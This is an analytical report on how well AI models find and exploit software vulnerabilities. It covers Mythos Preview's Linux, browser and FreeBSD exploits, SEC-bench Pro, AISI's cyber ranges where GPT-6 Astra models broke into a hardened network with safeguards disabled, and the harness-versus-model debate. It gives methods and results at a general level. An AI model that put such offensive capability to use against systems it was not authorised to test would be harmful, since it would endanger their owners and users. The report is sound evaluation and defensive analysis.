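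The model's unassisted work was impressive, but its target was fairly convenient. FreeBSD has a defence against this type of error, but it did not cover the affected code. FreeBSD also does not randomise where its kernel (the core of the operating system) is loaded in memory, so the model did not need a second flaw to find the kernel's location. The researchers admit that they might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable after reading the code, and learned otherwise only because the model tried to exploit it.

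Linux was a better test of layered defences. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to give an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control over it. In one, it used separate flaws to learn where the kernel sits in memory, read protected data and change what the kernel had stored. These exploits only work for an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. But although each defence could stop an attack that used a single flaw, the model got past it by finding another.

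The model also exploited flaws in every major web browser. In several, it found and combined the necessary flaws without help. The researchers then worked with it to make the exploits more serious. In one case, they combined its exploit with a sandbox escape and another flaw, producing a web page that let an attacker write to the kernel of a visitor's operating system. Their account does not show how much of that last stage the model could have done alone.

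In 2024, Dustin Childs doubted that a tool like Big Sleep would be much use to people without a program's source code. Anthropic's researchers later had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, then search both the reconstruction and the original for vulnerabilities. They report that this produced exploits for closed-source operating systems and uncovered flaws that gave them full control of smartphones.

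Outsiders could check very little of this in April 2026. The FreeBSD flaw was public, but for most of the others Anthropic published at most a cryptographic fingerprint, which cannot show that an exploit works. The researchers also said that the examples they were free to discuss were the simplest.

### Where Mythos Preview failed

Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that let an attacker write outside the permitted memory. An attacker could trigger many of them remotely. The researchers ran several thousand scans of the kernel's code, but the model never turned a remote flaw into a working exploit. The researchers attribute this to the kernel's layered defences.

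The contrast with the local exploits fits the idea that defences work by forcing an attacker to find more flaws. Someone who can already run programs on a machine can interact with its kernel in many ways, which gives them many places to look for the next flaw, while a remote attacker can only send it network traffic. But the several thousand scans were searches of the code, and the article does not give the number of serious exploitation attempts they included. Failure after a few attempts per flaw would be much weaker evidence than failure after hundreds.

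Mythos Preview also failed to produce a working exploit for a flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets a cloud company run several customers' systems on one computer while keeping them apart. Most of this monitor was written in a programming language that normally prevents memory errors, but such software has to bypass those protections where it deals directly with hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places. A malicious customer could use it to write outside the permitted memory of the host computer and could easily crash the host. The researchers thought the flaw could conceivably form part of a longer exploit.

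The two failures involve some of the most valuable targets in computing. Remote control of Linux machines would endanger much of the internet, and an escape from a virtual machine could expose one cloud customer's data to another. These failures therefore support the sceptics' case more than failures on obscure programs would. But they come from one model at one time. A month earlier, Opus 4.6's two successes in several hundred attempts had looked like good evidence of a limit.

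### Hours instead of weeks

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview took hours to produce exploits that expert penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, said would have taken them weeks. The figure of weeks is the testers' estimate, and nobody timed an expert exploiting the same flaws.

Such an estimate could be wrong in either direction. The testers may have allowed for dead ends that a skilled colleague would have avoided, or they may have underestimated the work because they had seen a finished solution. The article also doesn't report how many experts gave estimates, or for which exploits. If the researchers asked only about the most impressive cases, the typical saving would be smaller. Counting only the hours of a successful run also leaves out the time spent on failed runs, which a fair comparison would include.

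The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has produced more specific figures that depend on similar judgements. According to Digital Today, a Korean news site, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished a reverse-engineering task (working out how a program works without its source code) in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. A human expert might have needed about 12 hours. If these figures are accurate, the model was about 70 times faster, but this is a single task and did not involve building an exploit.

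AISI also estimates how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year. The measure covers cybersecurity tasks in general, so exploitation of the best-defended software may not be improving as quickly.

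Whether an exploit needs an expert may matter more to an attacker than how many hours it takes. An expert who spends three weeks on one exploit cannot work on another in that time, whereas a model that needs a day can run in many copies at once. Even if each copy took as long as the expert, the scarcity of experts would limit attackers much less.

### Reaching a flaw in a browser or kernel

Most of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models from several companies on 344 real flaws in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and the Linux kernel. These are three of the most difficult targets, and each has millions of lines of code.

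For each task, the agent received the vulnerable source code, the relevant part of the program, the type of flaw and the kind of error to expect. It did not receive the flaw's exact location or the original proof of concept. It had 90 minutes to create an input that triggered the flaw. The instructions forbade fuzzing, so it had to work mainly by understanding the code.

| Model | V8 (103 tasks) | SpiderMonkey (104) | Linux kernel (137) | All (344) |
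|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 44% | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 28% | 39% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, counting only tasks it finished in time | 61% | 58% | 91% | – |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 6% | 4% | 4% |

(GLM-5 is a Chinese model that anyone can download. It was the best of the three such models in the test.)

SEC-bench Pro counts a crash in a test version of the program as a success. Such a crash is a proof of concept, not an exploit, so the 58% and the Firefox result measure different abilities. But SEC-bench Pro does test a stage that any exploit for these programs must include, which is getting the program into the state where the flaw appears.

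That stage is harder in browsers than in the kernel. Lee and colleagues explain that programs make requests to the kernel in a fixed, structured form, so an agent mainly has to find the right requests and their order. A JavaScript engine rewrites and optimises code while running it, so the agent has to write a script that indirectly causes the engine to make a particular combination of conflicting assumptions. This is a plausible reason why GPT-5.5 scored much lower on both browsers.

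Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks. It solved most of those it finished, but these were probably easier on average, so it might not have solved the rest at the same rate with more time. Still, the time limit makes the results a poor guide to what an attacker with more time could do. Lee and colleagues used this older Claude model because safeguards stopped newer ones from doing the tasks.

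The researchers also checked why each program crashed. GPT-5.5 crashed V8 in 58 tasks, but only 49 of those crashes came from the intended flaw, and a test that looked only for crashes would have counted all 58. Agents also found two zero-days in V8 during the work, including a sandbox escape for which Google paid a $20,000 bounty.

### Newer models on real systems

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find zero-days in many well-defended systems and devise new exploits for them with no human directing the individual steps, if it has suitable tools and access. SecurityWeek reports that in one of the company's tests, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another, it combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. It also got a perfect score on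 ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known flaws into exploits.

If these descriptions are accurate, Astra escaped a browser's sandbox, which the exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test did not have to do. But OpenAI tested its own model, and SecurityWeek's summary does not identify the browser or give the number of attempts the escape took.

Irregular, an outside company, reports more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes its FrontierCyber challenges, in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware and try to achieve a specific security goal. Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

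Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels are an imprecise guide to what is difficult for a model. They may reflect what is difficult for people, or the samples may be small. Still, Astra more than doubled its predecessor's success rate on the Hard challenges but solved none of the Elite ones, which is good evidence that some targets were still too difficult for it.

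### Breaking into a whole network

An exploit for one program is often only part of an attack. An intruder may have to move through a company's network, gain new permissions on each machine and recover when a step fails. AISI tests how well models do this using cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model works alone towards a goal.

AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and was the first model to complete a range that simulates an industrial control system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports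 that GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones. But AISI had deliberately built a route through that network, which had no active defenders or defensive software, so a sceptic could reasonably say the models were only following a prepared route.

AISI's new range, Zero Energy, has no prepared trail. AISI staff spent five months building the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, such as a dedicated computer for administrators and encrypted or signed internal traffic. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in every time they completed a run.

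GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The median time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and the median cost was $168 and $429 respectively (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

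GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it is reliable on this network. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, it would succeed in all 12 less than 5% of the time. But every run used the same network, so the results are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

The models were told to gain administrative control over the research department's Windows computers and got no further guidance. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, using knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its earlier ranges. This is the most direct outside evidence that models can do more than apply known techniques, but an attack on a network may exploit how its parts fit together without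 requiring a difficult exploit for any one program.

The test conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- Nobody was watching. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- AISI switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login data, because they did not work well inside the simulation.
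- The computers lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that were supposed to stand in the way.

The router mistake matters most to the question of whether the models could have broken in from outside. They had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' abilities but not what a member of the public could get them to do.

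The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. This could have helped the models by leaving them less to search, or hindered them, because real companies often have forgotten machines and careless employees that give an attacker an easier way in. The models also had no internet access. AISI regards the result as a minimum, because better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve on it.

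No human team has attempted the Zero Energy range under timed conditions, so the model's result, like the penetration testers' estimate, provides no direct comparison with experts. Some press coverage contrasted the five hours the model took to solve the range with the five months people spent building it, but as Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with building one.

### Which version of the claim survives

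The evidence now strongly suggests that models can write some difficult exploits without an expert supplying the hard steps. The Linux exploits that combined several flaws are enough to show this if Anthropic has described them accurately. The public FreeBSD case, which involved an easier target, and AISI's tests of another company's models also support this conclusion, and neither requires trusting Anthropic's account.

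Experts working without AI may well need a long time to develop subtle exploits, and the penetration testers' estimate of weeks supports this. But the time experts need is no longer a reliable guide to how long an attack will take, because a model can do at least some of the work in hours.

The evidence does support a narrower claim, that hard barriers on the best-defended targets can still stop a model working alone. Mythos Preview failed on remote Linux flaws and the virtual machine monitor, and Astra failed on the Elite challenges. The lack of any test in which the models had to get past defenders who were looking for them also supports the claim, although this is missing evidence rather than evidence of failure. The Linux and virtual-machine failures date from April, and stronger models have appeared since, so they are a poor basis for predicting that such exploits will need experts for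 a long time to come.

Criminals have so far had little need for exploits of this kind. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, mostly in organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

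## How much of the result depends on human skill and tooling?

Finding a vulnerability takes four kinds of work: choosing where to look, searching, confirming that a suspected flaw is real, and judging how much it matters. People and machines shared this work differently in the cases described so far:

| Case | Choosing where to look | Searching | Confirming | Judging importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
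| SQLite flaw, 2024 | People chose the program and the code changes | Agent | Crash in a test version | People |
| Big Sleep's 20 flaws, 2025 | People chose the programs | Agent | Agent reproduced each flaw | An expert checked each report |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, 2026 | People chose the program, and the model ranked its files | Agents | Agents ran the program | An agent removed minor flaws, then experts checked the most severe |
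| Mythos scan of curl, 2026 | People chose the program | Agents | Agents reread the code | curl's developers rejected four of five |

Models first took over searching for vulnerabilities, and then confirming them where they could run the program and watch for a crash. People still chose which software to search and made the final decision about how important each finding was. The table doesn't show how much of the searching depends on the model and how much on expertise people have built into the harness. This question became a public dispute in April 2026 because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview on the grounds that the model itself was exceptional.

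### Eight small models and one FreeBSD function

Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within two days of Anthropic's announcement, that the advantage lies in the system around the model. He co-founded AISLE, which sells such a system. He isolated the function containing the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found and exploited, and gave it to eight inexpensive models with a note on where its data came from. Each model had to answer in a single reply, without tools. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time.

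The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models worked out the whole chain of mistakes, although Fort's prompt had pointed them towards the faulty comparison. Another model rated the FreeBSD flaw critical but called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort calls the models' ability "jagged" because it doesn't rise smoothly with size or price.

Critics objected that finding a flaw is a different task from recognising it in code that someone has already singled out. FreeBSD's kernel has about 7.5 million lines, and Fort had shown the models one function. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Fort's test to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort had acknowledged in his post that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone, but he thought a good harness would narrow down the code for them.

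Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gives an idea of how much the narrowing helps. The company, which sells code scanners, tested five models eight times on each flaw. Given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of 80 runs. Given just the FreeBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the problem in all 24 of their runs. Mythos Preview's agents had also started from one file each, so Semgrep's whole-file test was closer to Anthropic's method than Fort's test was.

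The models Fort tested also raised false alarms. A reader gave one of them the corrected FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable and corrected versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but still reported it in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. If one function in a thousand contained such a flaw and the models behaved the same way on the other 999, they would report about 666 false flaws along with the real one. The false-alarm rate on other functions is probably lower, since a newly repaired function closely resembles a vulnerable one, but nobody could use these models alone to search a kernel. Fort drew the same conclusion and treated it as a further argument for the harness.

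Commentators often cited the test as showing more than it did. A penetration tester makes this point in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* and adds that Bruce Schneier, who relied on the test when he called Mythos marketing hype, apparently advises AISLE.

### From one function to a whole kernel

Fort answered the haystack objection by building a simple scanner. *System Over Model* describes running it on about 35,000 files in FreeBSD's kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. For each file, the model wrote a short briefing, looked for flaws, and then reviewed its findings sceptically over several rounds, when it could also search the rest of the code. It never ran the program or decided where to look next. The scan took ten hours, and all of Fort's experiments that weekend cost under $100.

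Hundreds of findings passed the model's own review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest, with help from coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team began investigating another, a memory-safety bug about 26 years old whose severity was still undecided. A very cheap model had therefore produced leads to unknown bugs without anyone telling it where to look, but it could not reliably separate good leads from bad ones.

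The scanner reduced false alarms. Three of the models took part in both of Fort's tests. On the corrected FreeBSD code, they raised false alarms in four of nine runs when they saw only the function, and in one of nine inside the scanner. But they also detected the real flaw in only six of nine runs inside the scanner, down from all nine, perhaps because they had to read the whole file. Fort concedes that such a simple scanner would probably miss much of what AISLE's full system has found in OpenSSL, and he does not claim that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

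In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar independently reran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the famous flaw, using two models that anyone can download. The first run with Google's Gemma missed that flaw and approved 30 other suspected flaws, only one of which was real. When clearbluejar repeated the search of the vulnerable file 17 times, Gemma found the flaw every time, so the first miss was bad luck. Adding a step that made the model trace whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw cut the 30 findings to five without changing the model, though all five still needed checking by hand. clearbluejar teaches a course on building such systems, but has published the code and results.

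AISLE's full system has done better. AISLE reports credit for three FreeBSD security advisories in a release cycle in which Anthropic also received credit for three. This is good evidence that an outside company could match Anthropic's output in that cycle. It doesn't show how much of AISLE's result came from the harness and how much from the model, because AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's.

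### Changing one and keeping the other

AISLE sells a harness and Anthropic sells a model, so the most useful evidence comes from comparisons that change one and keep the other fixed. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and harness on a working product whose flaws were not yet public. With four of the models, they also compared a prompt that simply asked for vulnerabilities with one that included detailed instructions and a map of how the program's functions call one another.

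The extra guidance raised the number of flaws found, weighted by severity, by 86% for a small Gemma model, 36% for the mid-range GLM-5.1 and 20% for the low-cost Composer 2.5. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, gained only 2%, within the normal variation between runs, though it raised fewer false alarms. Even without the extra guidance, requests went through a harness that picked out suspicious files, let an agent explore them and made the model recheck its findings. The 2% therefore measures only the effect of the extra guidance on GPT-5.5, and the harness as a whole may have helped it far more.

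*VEX-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI can judge whether a known flaw in a third-party component affects the program that uses it. Switching between two general-purpose harnesses changed the results modestly, but one harness used two to four times as much text as the other.

The choice of model can greatly affect the result. According to the penetration tester's review, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. The benchmark tests exploitation, where Fort himself thought the strongest models might have a real advantage.

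Different models also find different flaws. In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) reports that the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in one harness on the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms from 446 findings, 121 possible issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three. Chance probably accounts for part of this, because a model finds different flaws each time it searches. But in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, one run typically found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain so little overlap.

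Sprague (2026) warns in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that everyone who hunts with the same models has the same blind spots, a common argument for keeping people involved. She runs HackerOne, which connects companies with human bug hunters. Using several models would be a cheaper partial remedy, although Echo's experiment could not reveal any flaw that all three models missed.

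### Windows without the source code

All these tests gave the models source code. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, tested agents on Windows components without it. They chose 20 components with 379 functions that another program can call. Of these functions, 64 were vulnerable, all because of race conditions that corrupt memory. The researchers compared two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with SLYP, an agent they had built for this work.

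With basic tools for reading compiled programs, Codex found 61 of the 64 vulnerable functions and Claude Code found 49, while SLYP found all 64. These figures combine each agent's best of three runs on every component. The list of 64 came largely from the same agents' reports, so a flaw that they all missed would not lower any agent's score.

To confirm a flaw, an agent had to write a program that crashed the component while a debugger recorded the cause. The researchers supplied 40 cases and told the agents which functions were involved.

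| Set-up | Confirmed with GPT-5.4 | Confirmed with Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General agent, default tools | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| General agent that can also compile and run its tests | 13 | 13 |
| General agent with all the specialised tools | 22 | 26 |
| SLYP with all the specialised tools | 23 | 27 |

(The general agent was Codex for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for Opus 4.6.)

The default agents scored zero because they had no way to run anything on the Windows machine, so the zeros don't measure the models' ability. Once the agents could run things there, each confirmed 13 cases. When they also had tools for looking up how to start and address each component, they performed almost as well as SLYP. The choice of model also affected the results. With identical tools, SLYP confirmed 27 cases using Opus 4.6 but only five using the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

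The project found 39 zero-days in Windows, eight of them in kernel drivers, and earned $203,000 in bounties from Microsoft. People chose which components to search and what kind of flaw to look for, wrote more than 28,000 lines of code, and checked every candidate by hand.

These results and the study of 24 configurations concern different kinds of help, which is why they seem to conflict over how much a strong model needs its harness. When a strong model has the source code, it can work out how the functions connect, so giving it a map of them adds little. But it cannot check whether a flaw is real on a machine unless the harness gives it a way to use that machine. Compiled code is an intermediate case because it hides many of the connections between functions. Tools that trace those connections helped raise the number of vulnerable functions Claude Code found from 49 to 62.

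### Where researchers had to step in

Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, describe people's day-to-day work in such a project. Their team at Arizona State University used agents on Linux, Apple's XNU kernel, Windows drivers, the built-in software of small devices, and web applications. In every search, the agent first studied the target, then narrowed the search to likely parts and kinds of flaw, proposed specific flaws, tested them, and passed on those that survived for reporting or repair. The team found this more effective than simply asking for vulnerabilities, but they were reporting from experience and ran no controlled comparison.

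Fuzzing with the help of a language model produced about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, and more than 20 of the bugs have received CVEs. One bug was a race condition that four years of continuous fuzzing had missed. The language-model agent identified the related functions for the fuzzer to concentrate on, and after the crash it worked out the cause in several hours without human help.

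The agent needed an expert's help to build the exploit. It spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's defences, until a researcher saw that an unrelated part of the kernel could provide a way around it. With that hint and some advice on which techniques suited the flaw, the agent finished an exploit that won $10,000 from Google. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps. But they used Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview has since built several exploits against Linux by combining flaws, so the need for human expertise may already be smaller.

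On web applications, people were needed mainly to judge whether the reported flaws were real. Agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 applications, and ran a proof of concept for each on their own copy of the application. A second group of agents discarded half the reports, but the researchers still found many false alarms among the rest. Some of the attacks worked only in a test environment. One agent reported that a user could reach another user's data, but the business rules allowed both users to see it. Running the proof of concept could not reveal that mistake, because the access was real.

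The agent sometimes directed the researchers. While testing a device's Bluetooth connection, it asked them to buy equipment for recording the traffic and recommended specific products. It also needed someone to operate the hardware. The team once forgot to start the decompiler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into something like source code. The model used a cruder tool and still found problems, even though the team had generally found models ineffective on compiled code without a decompiler.

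### Six hours with no coding experience

In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding a vulnerability in six hours with two free AI models. He reports for CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, and has no coding experience. The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress add-on that lets administrators manage files and edit code and has more than 40,000 active installations. An attacker could use the flaw to trick a logged-in administrator's browser into changing the site.

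AI helped Otto choose a target as well as search it. He had already ruled out abandoned programs, which hardly anyone uses, and Linux, which thousands of researchers examine. Google's Gemini suggested well-made but complex software in between, such as WordPress add-ons that handle files. It also explained what to install and what to look for, as well as terms he did not know. But Otto already knew from his job which kinds of software attackers favour, and specialists at Patchstack, a company that handles WordPress vulnerability reports, validated his finding within about a day. The flaw received a CVE.

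This is one success, and a reporter who had found nothing might not have published the story. It still shows that a beginner can now find a real flaw in widely used software, at least if the target is fairly easy. A year earlier, an expert had less success with harder targets. Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Bugs Are Learning a Hard Truth* (2025) describes how Kat Traxler, a researcher at the security company Vectra, entered a contest to take over widely used cloud software without logging in. One of her two models dismissed too many leads and the other pursued too many, so she had to decide which were worth following. After weeks of work, she had found several lesser flaws but none that qualified. Otto had newer models, but the choice of target probably explains more of the difference.

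### Will AI take over most vulnerability research?

Thomas Ptacek, who was paid for 15 years to find and exploit vulnerabilities, predicts in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that agents will replace most human work in the field. He thinks a shortage of expert attention has long helped protect software, because the few people able to build difficult exploits concentrated on valuable targets such as browsers. He estimates that they spent about 80% of their time on slow puzzles, such as learning how a program stores its fonts in memory. Models have already learned from vast amounts of source code and from every documented kind of flaw. They also don't get bored, and they can test an exploit by seeing whether it works.

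Nicholas Carlini, who led the Mythos Preview study, told Ptacek about a simple method he had used with Opus 4.6. A short script gave the agent each source file in turn with the same brief request, then had it check its own reports. Ptacek, who had expected agents to need sophisticated analysis tools, puts the success rate at almost 100%. He sees this as an example of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise.

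The veteran researchers Ptacek consulted agreed with the direction of his forecast but not all of it. One expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult, and people who could combine agents with program analysis tools to do best. Another expected agents to produce endless variations on documented themes, but pointed out that many techniques have never been written down. Ptacek accepts that this leaves a role for people at the very top of the field.

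The evidence on tools so far favours Ptacek when the source code is available and his critic when it is not. But tool-building may not remain a human speciality, since GPT-6.2 Astra built and repaired its own tools while breaking into AISI's network.

Others reply that experts will move from searching for vulnerabilities to directing the work and making judgements, as Traxler did when she refereed between her models. Human direction seems less likely to remain necessary than human judgement. Ptacek expects attackers to aim at everything instead of choosing targets carefully, Fort's scanner read every file, and Gemini helped a beginner choose his target. Judgement has been harder to hand over to models because it can depend on facts outside the code, such as what a business allows its users to see.

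Even if the reply is right, Ptacek's forecast could still come true. Fort examined 30 to 40 candidates from a kernel of 7.5 million lines, more than any one person could have read. His judgement was essential, but the machine had done nearly all the searching. If this division of labour becomes usual, experts will still be needed, but most of their former work will disappear. How many are needed will depend largely on how many of the machines' reports are wrong.

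## How many reported flaws are real, and how serious are they?

A company that announces a thousand AI-found vulnerabilities may not separate four questions: whether each report is true, whether it describes a security flaw or only a bug, whether the flaw is new, and how severe it is.

A sanitizer can confirm only that a reported flaw is real. The crash in the recipe program may still be an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability, depending on where people get their recipes. If it is a vulnerability, someone else may have already reported it, and an attacker may be able to use it only to crash the program, not to take over the computer.

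These questions came up in February 2026, after Anthropic announced that it had validated more than 500 high-severity flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6. Joe Malcolm looked up the three examples the company had publicised and reported on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that none seemed to have a CVE and two of the fixes had not yet appeared in a release. He also wondered whether the maintainers agreed the flaws were significant, according to *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* by SRLabs, a company that sells security audits.

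Maintainers often fix flaws without requesting a CVE, so a missing CVE doesn't show that a flaw is harmless. They may also fix a flaw without thinking it dangerous. One of the three examples was in OpenSC, a library for smart cards. Another member of the list pointed to a discussion there in which a developer proposed replacing an old text-handling function partly because it attracted warnings and CVE reports. The list member took this as an attempt to stop the reports, not to remove a danger.

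### curl before and after March 2026

The curl project aims to publish every security report once it has dealt with it, including the ones it rejects, so readers can follow what happened to the reports as AI models improved.

At first, most of the AI-written vulnerability reports sent to curl were worthless, and maintainers called them "AI slop". In the last full week of December 2025, the project received nine reports and confirmed one. Stenberg (2025) wrote in his weekly letter that some of the others took a long time to disprove. Almost every reporter was using AI by then, and one sent a report 736 lines long. Such a report takes its sender little effort, and curl was offering a reward for any that proved correct.

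The project ended the rewards at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Fewer reports arrived, but in his letter of 12 February Stenberg (2026) could not tell whether the drop would last or was only an effect of the move, and some slop had already arrived through GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) complains that GitHub gave the team no way to publish invalid reports clearly marked as invalid, or to label and count the slop. The project therefore moved reports back to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

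The next reports were much better. Stenberg calls the new period "high quality chaos" and dates its start to about March. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of his April post, says that the number of reports doubled again while the share the team confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15% or 16%. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to daniel.haxx.se.

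Ending the rewards may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because maintainers of dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, described the same trend in a Mastodon poll. By October, Stenberg wrote that invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI. He no longer calls them slop because they are typically accurate, though far too long.

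The reports were often accurate but did not describe vulnerabilities. In one week of April the team received seven reports and confirmed one. Stenberg (2026) wrote in that week's letter that good reports still tended to describe what the team considered "just bugs", and in several recent cases only unclear documentation. People find it hard to tell bugs from vulnerabilities too. A week later, Stenberg (2026) confirmed a vulnerability, then changed his mind and reclassified it as a bug.

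Good reports also take more work than bad ones, because someone has to investigate them properly. To recover, the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, which Stenberg called possibly their best decision in a long while. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. More than 90% of submissions over the previous few years had quickly proved to be below high severity. The team considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but under the programme's rules someone else could then issue CVE entries for them.

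A sanitizer would have missed most of the confirmed flaws. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg attributes only 14 of them to mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. He doesn't say how many of the 81 an AI found, but AI was involved in nearly every report, so it must have contributed to the reports of many of the other 67.

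### Forty-five findings from OSS Scanner

On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. The service had rated one of medium severity and 44 low. The curl team went through them all and reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
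| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The incorrect report recommended replacing curl's correct method with an inferior one, which would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The true-positive rate here is 91% if any real problem counts, and 11% if only vulnerabilities count. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up about 43% of the reports to curl earlier in the year and 80% here. The increase is partly because the team raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs here might have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring.

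In that December week, curl had also confirmed 11% of its reports as vulnerabilities, though a week is a small sample. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities doesn't show how much more useful OSS Scanner's findings were. Of its 45 findings, 41 gave the team something to fix, whereas the slop of 2025 had wasted the team's time.

Many of the new findings are also rather theoretical. Stenberg describes models that combine curl's options in sequences nobody is likely to use, then report the strange result as a security problem. Such a report can be accurate and new, and even be assigned a CVE, without making any user safer.

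### How Anthropic reached nearly 3,900

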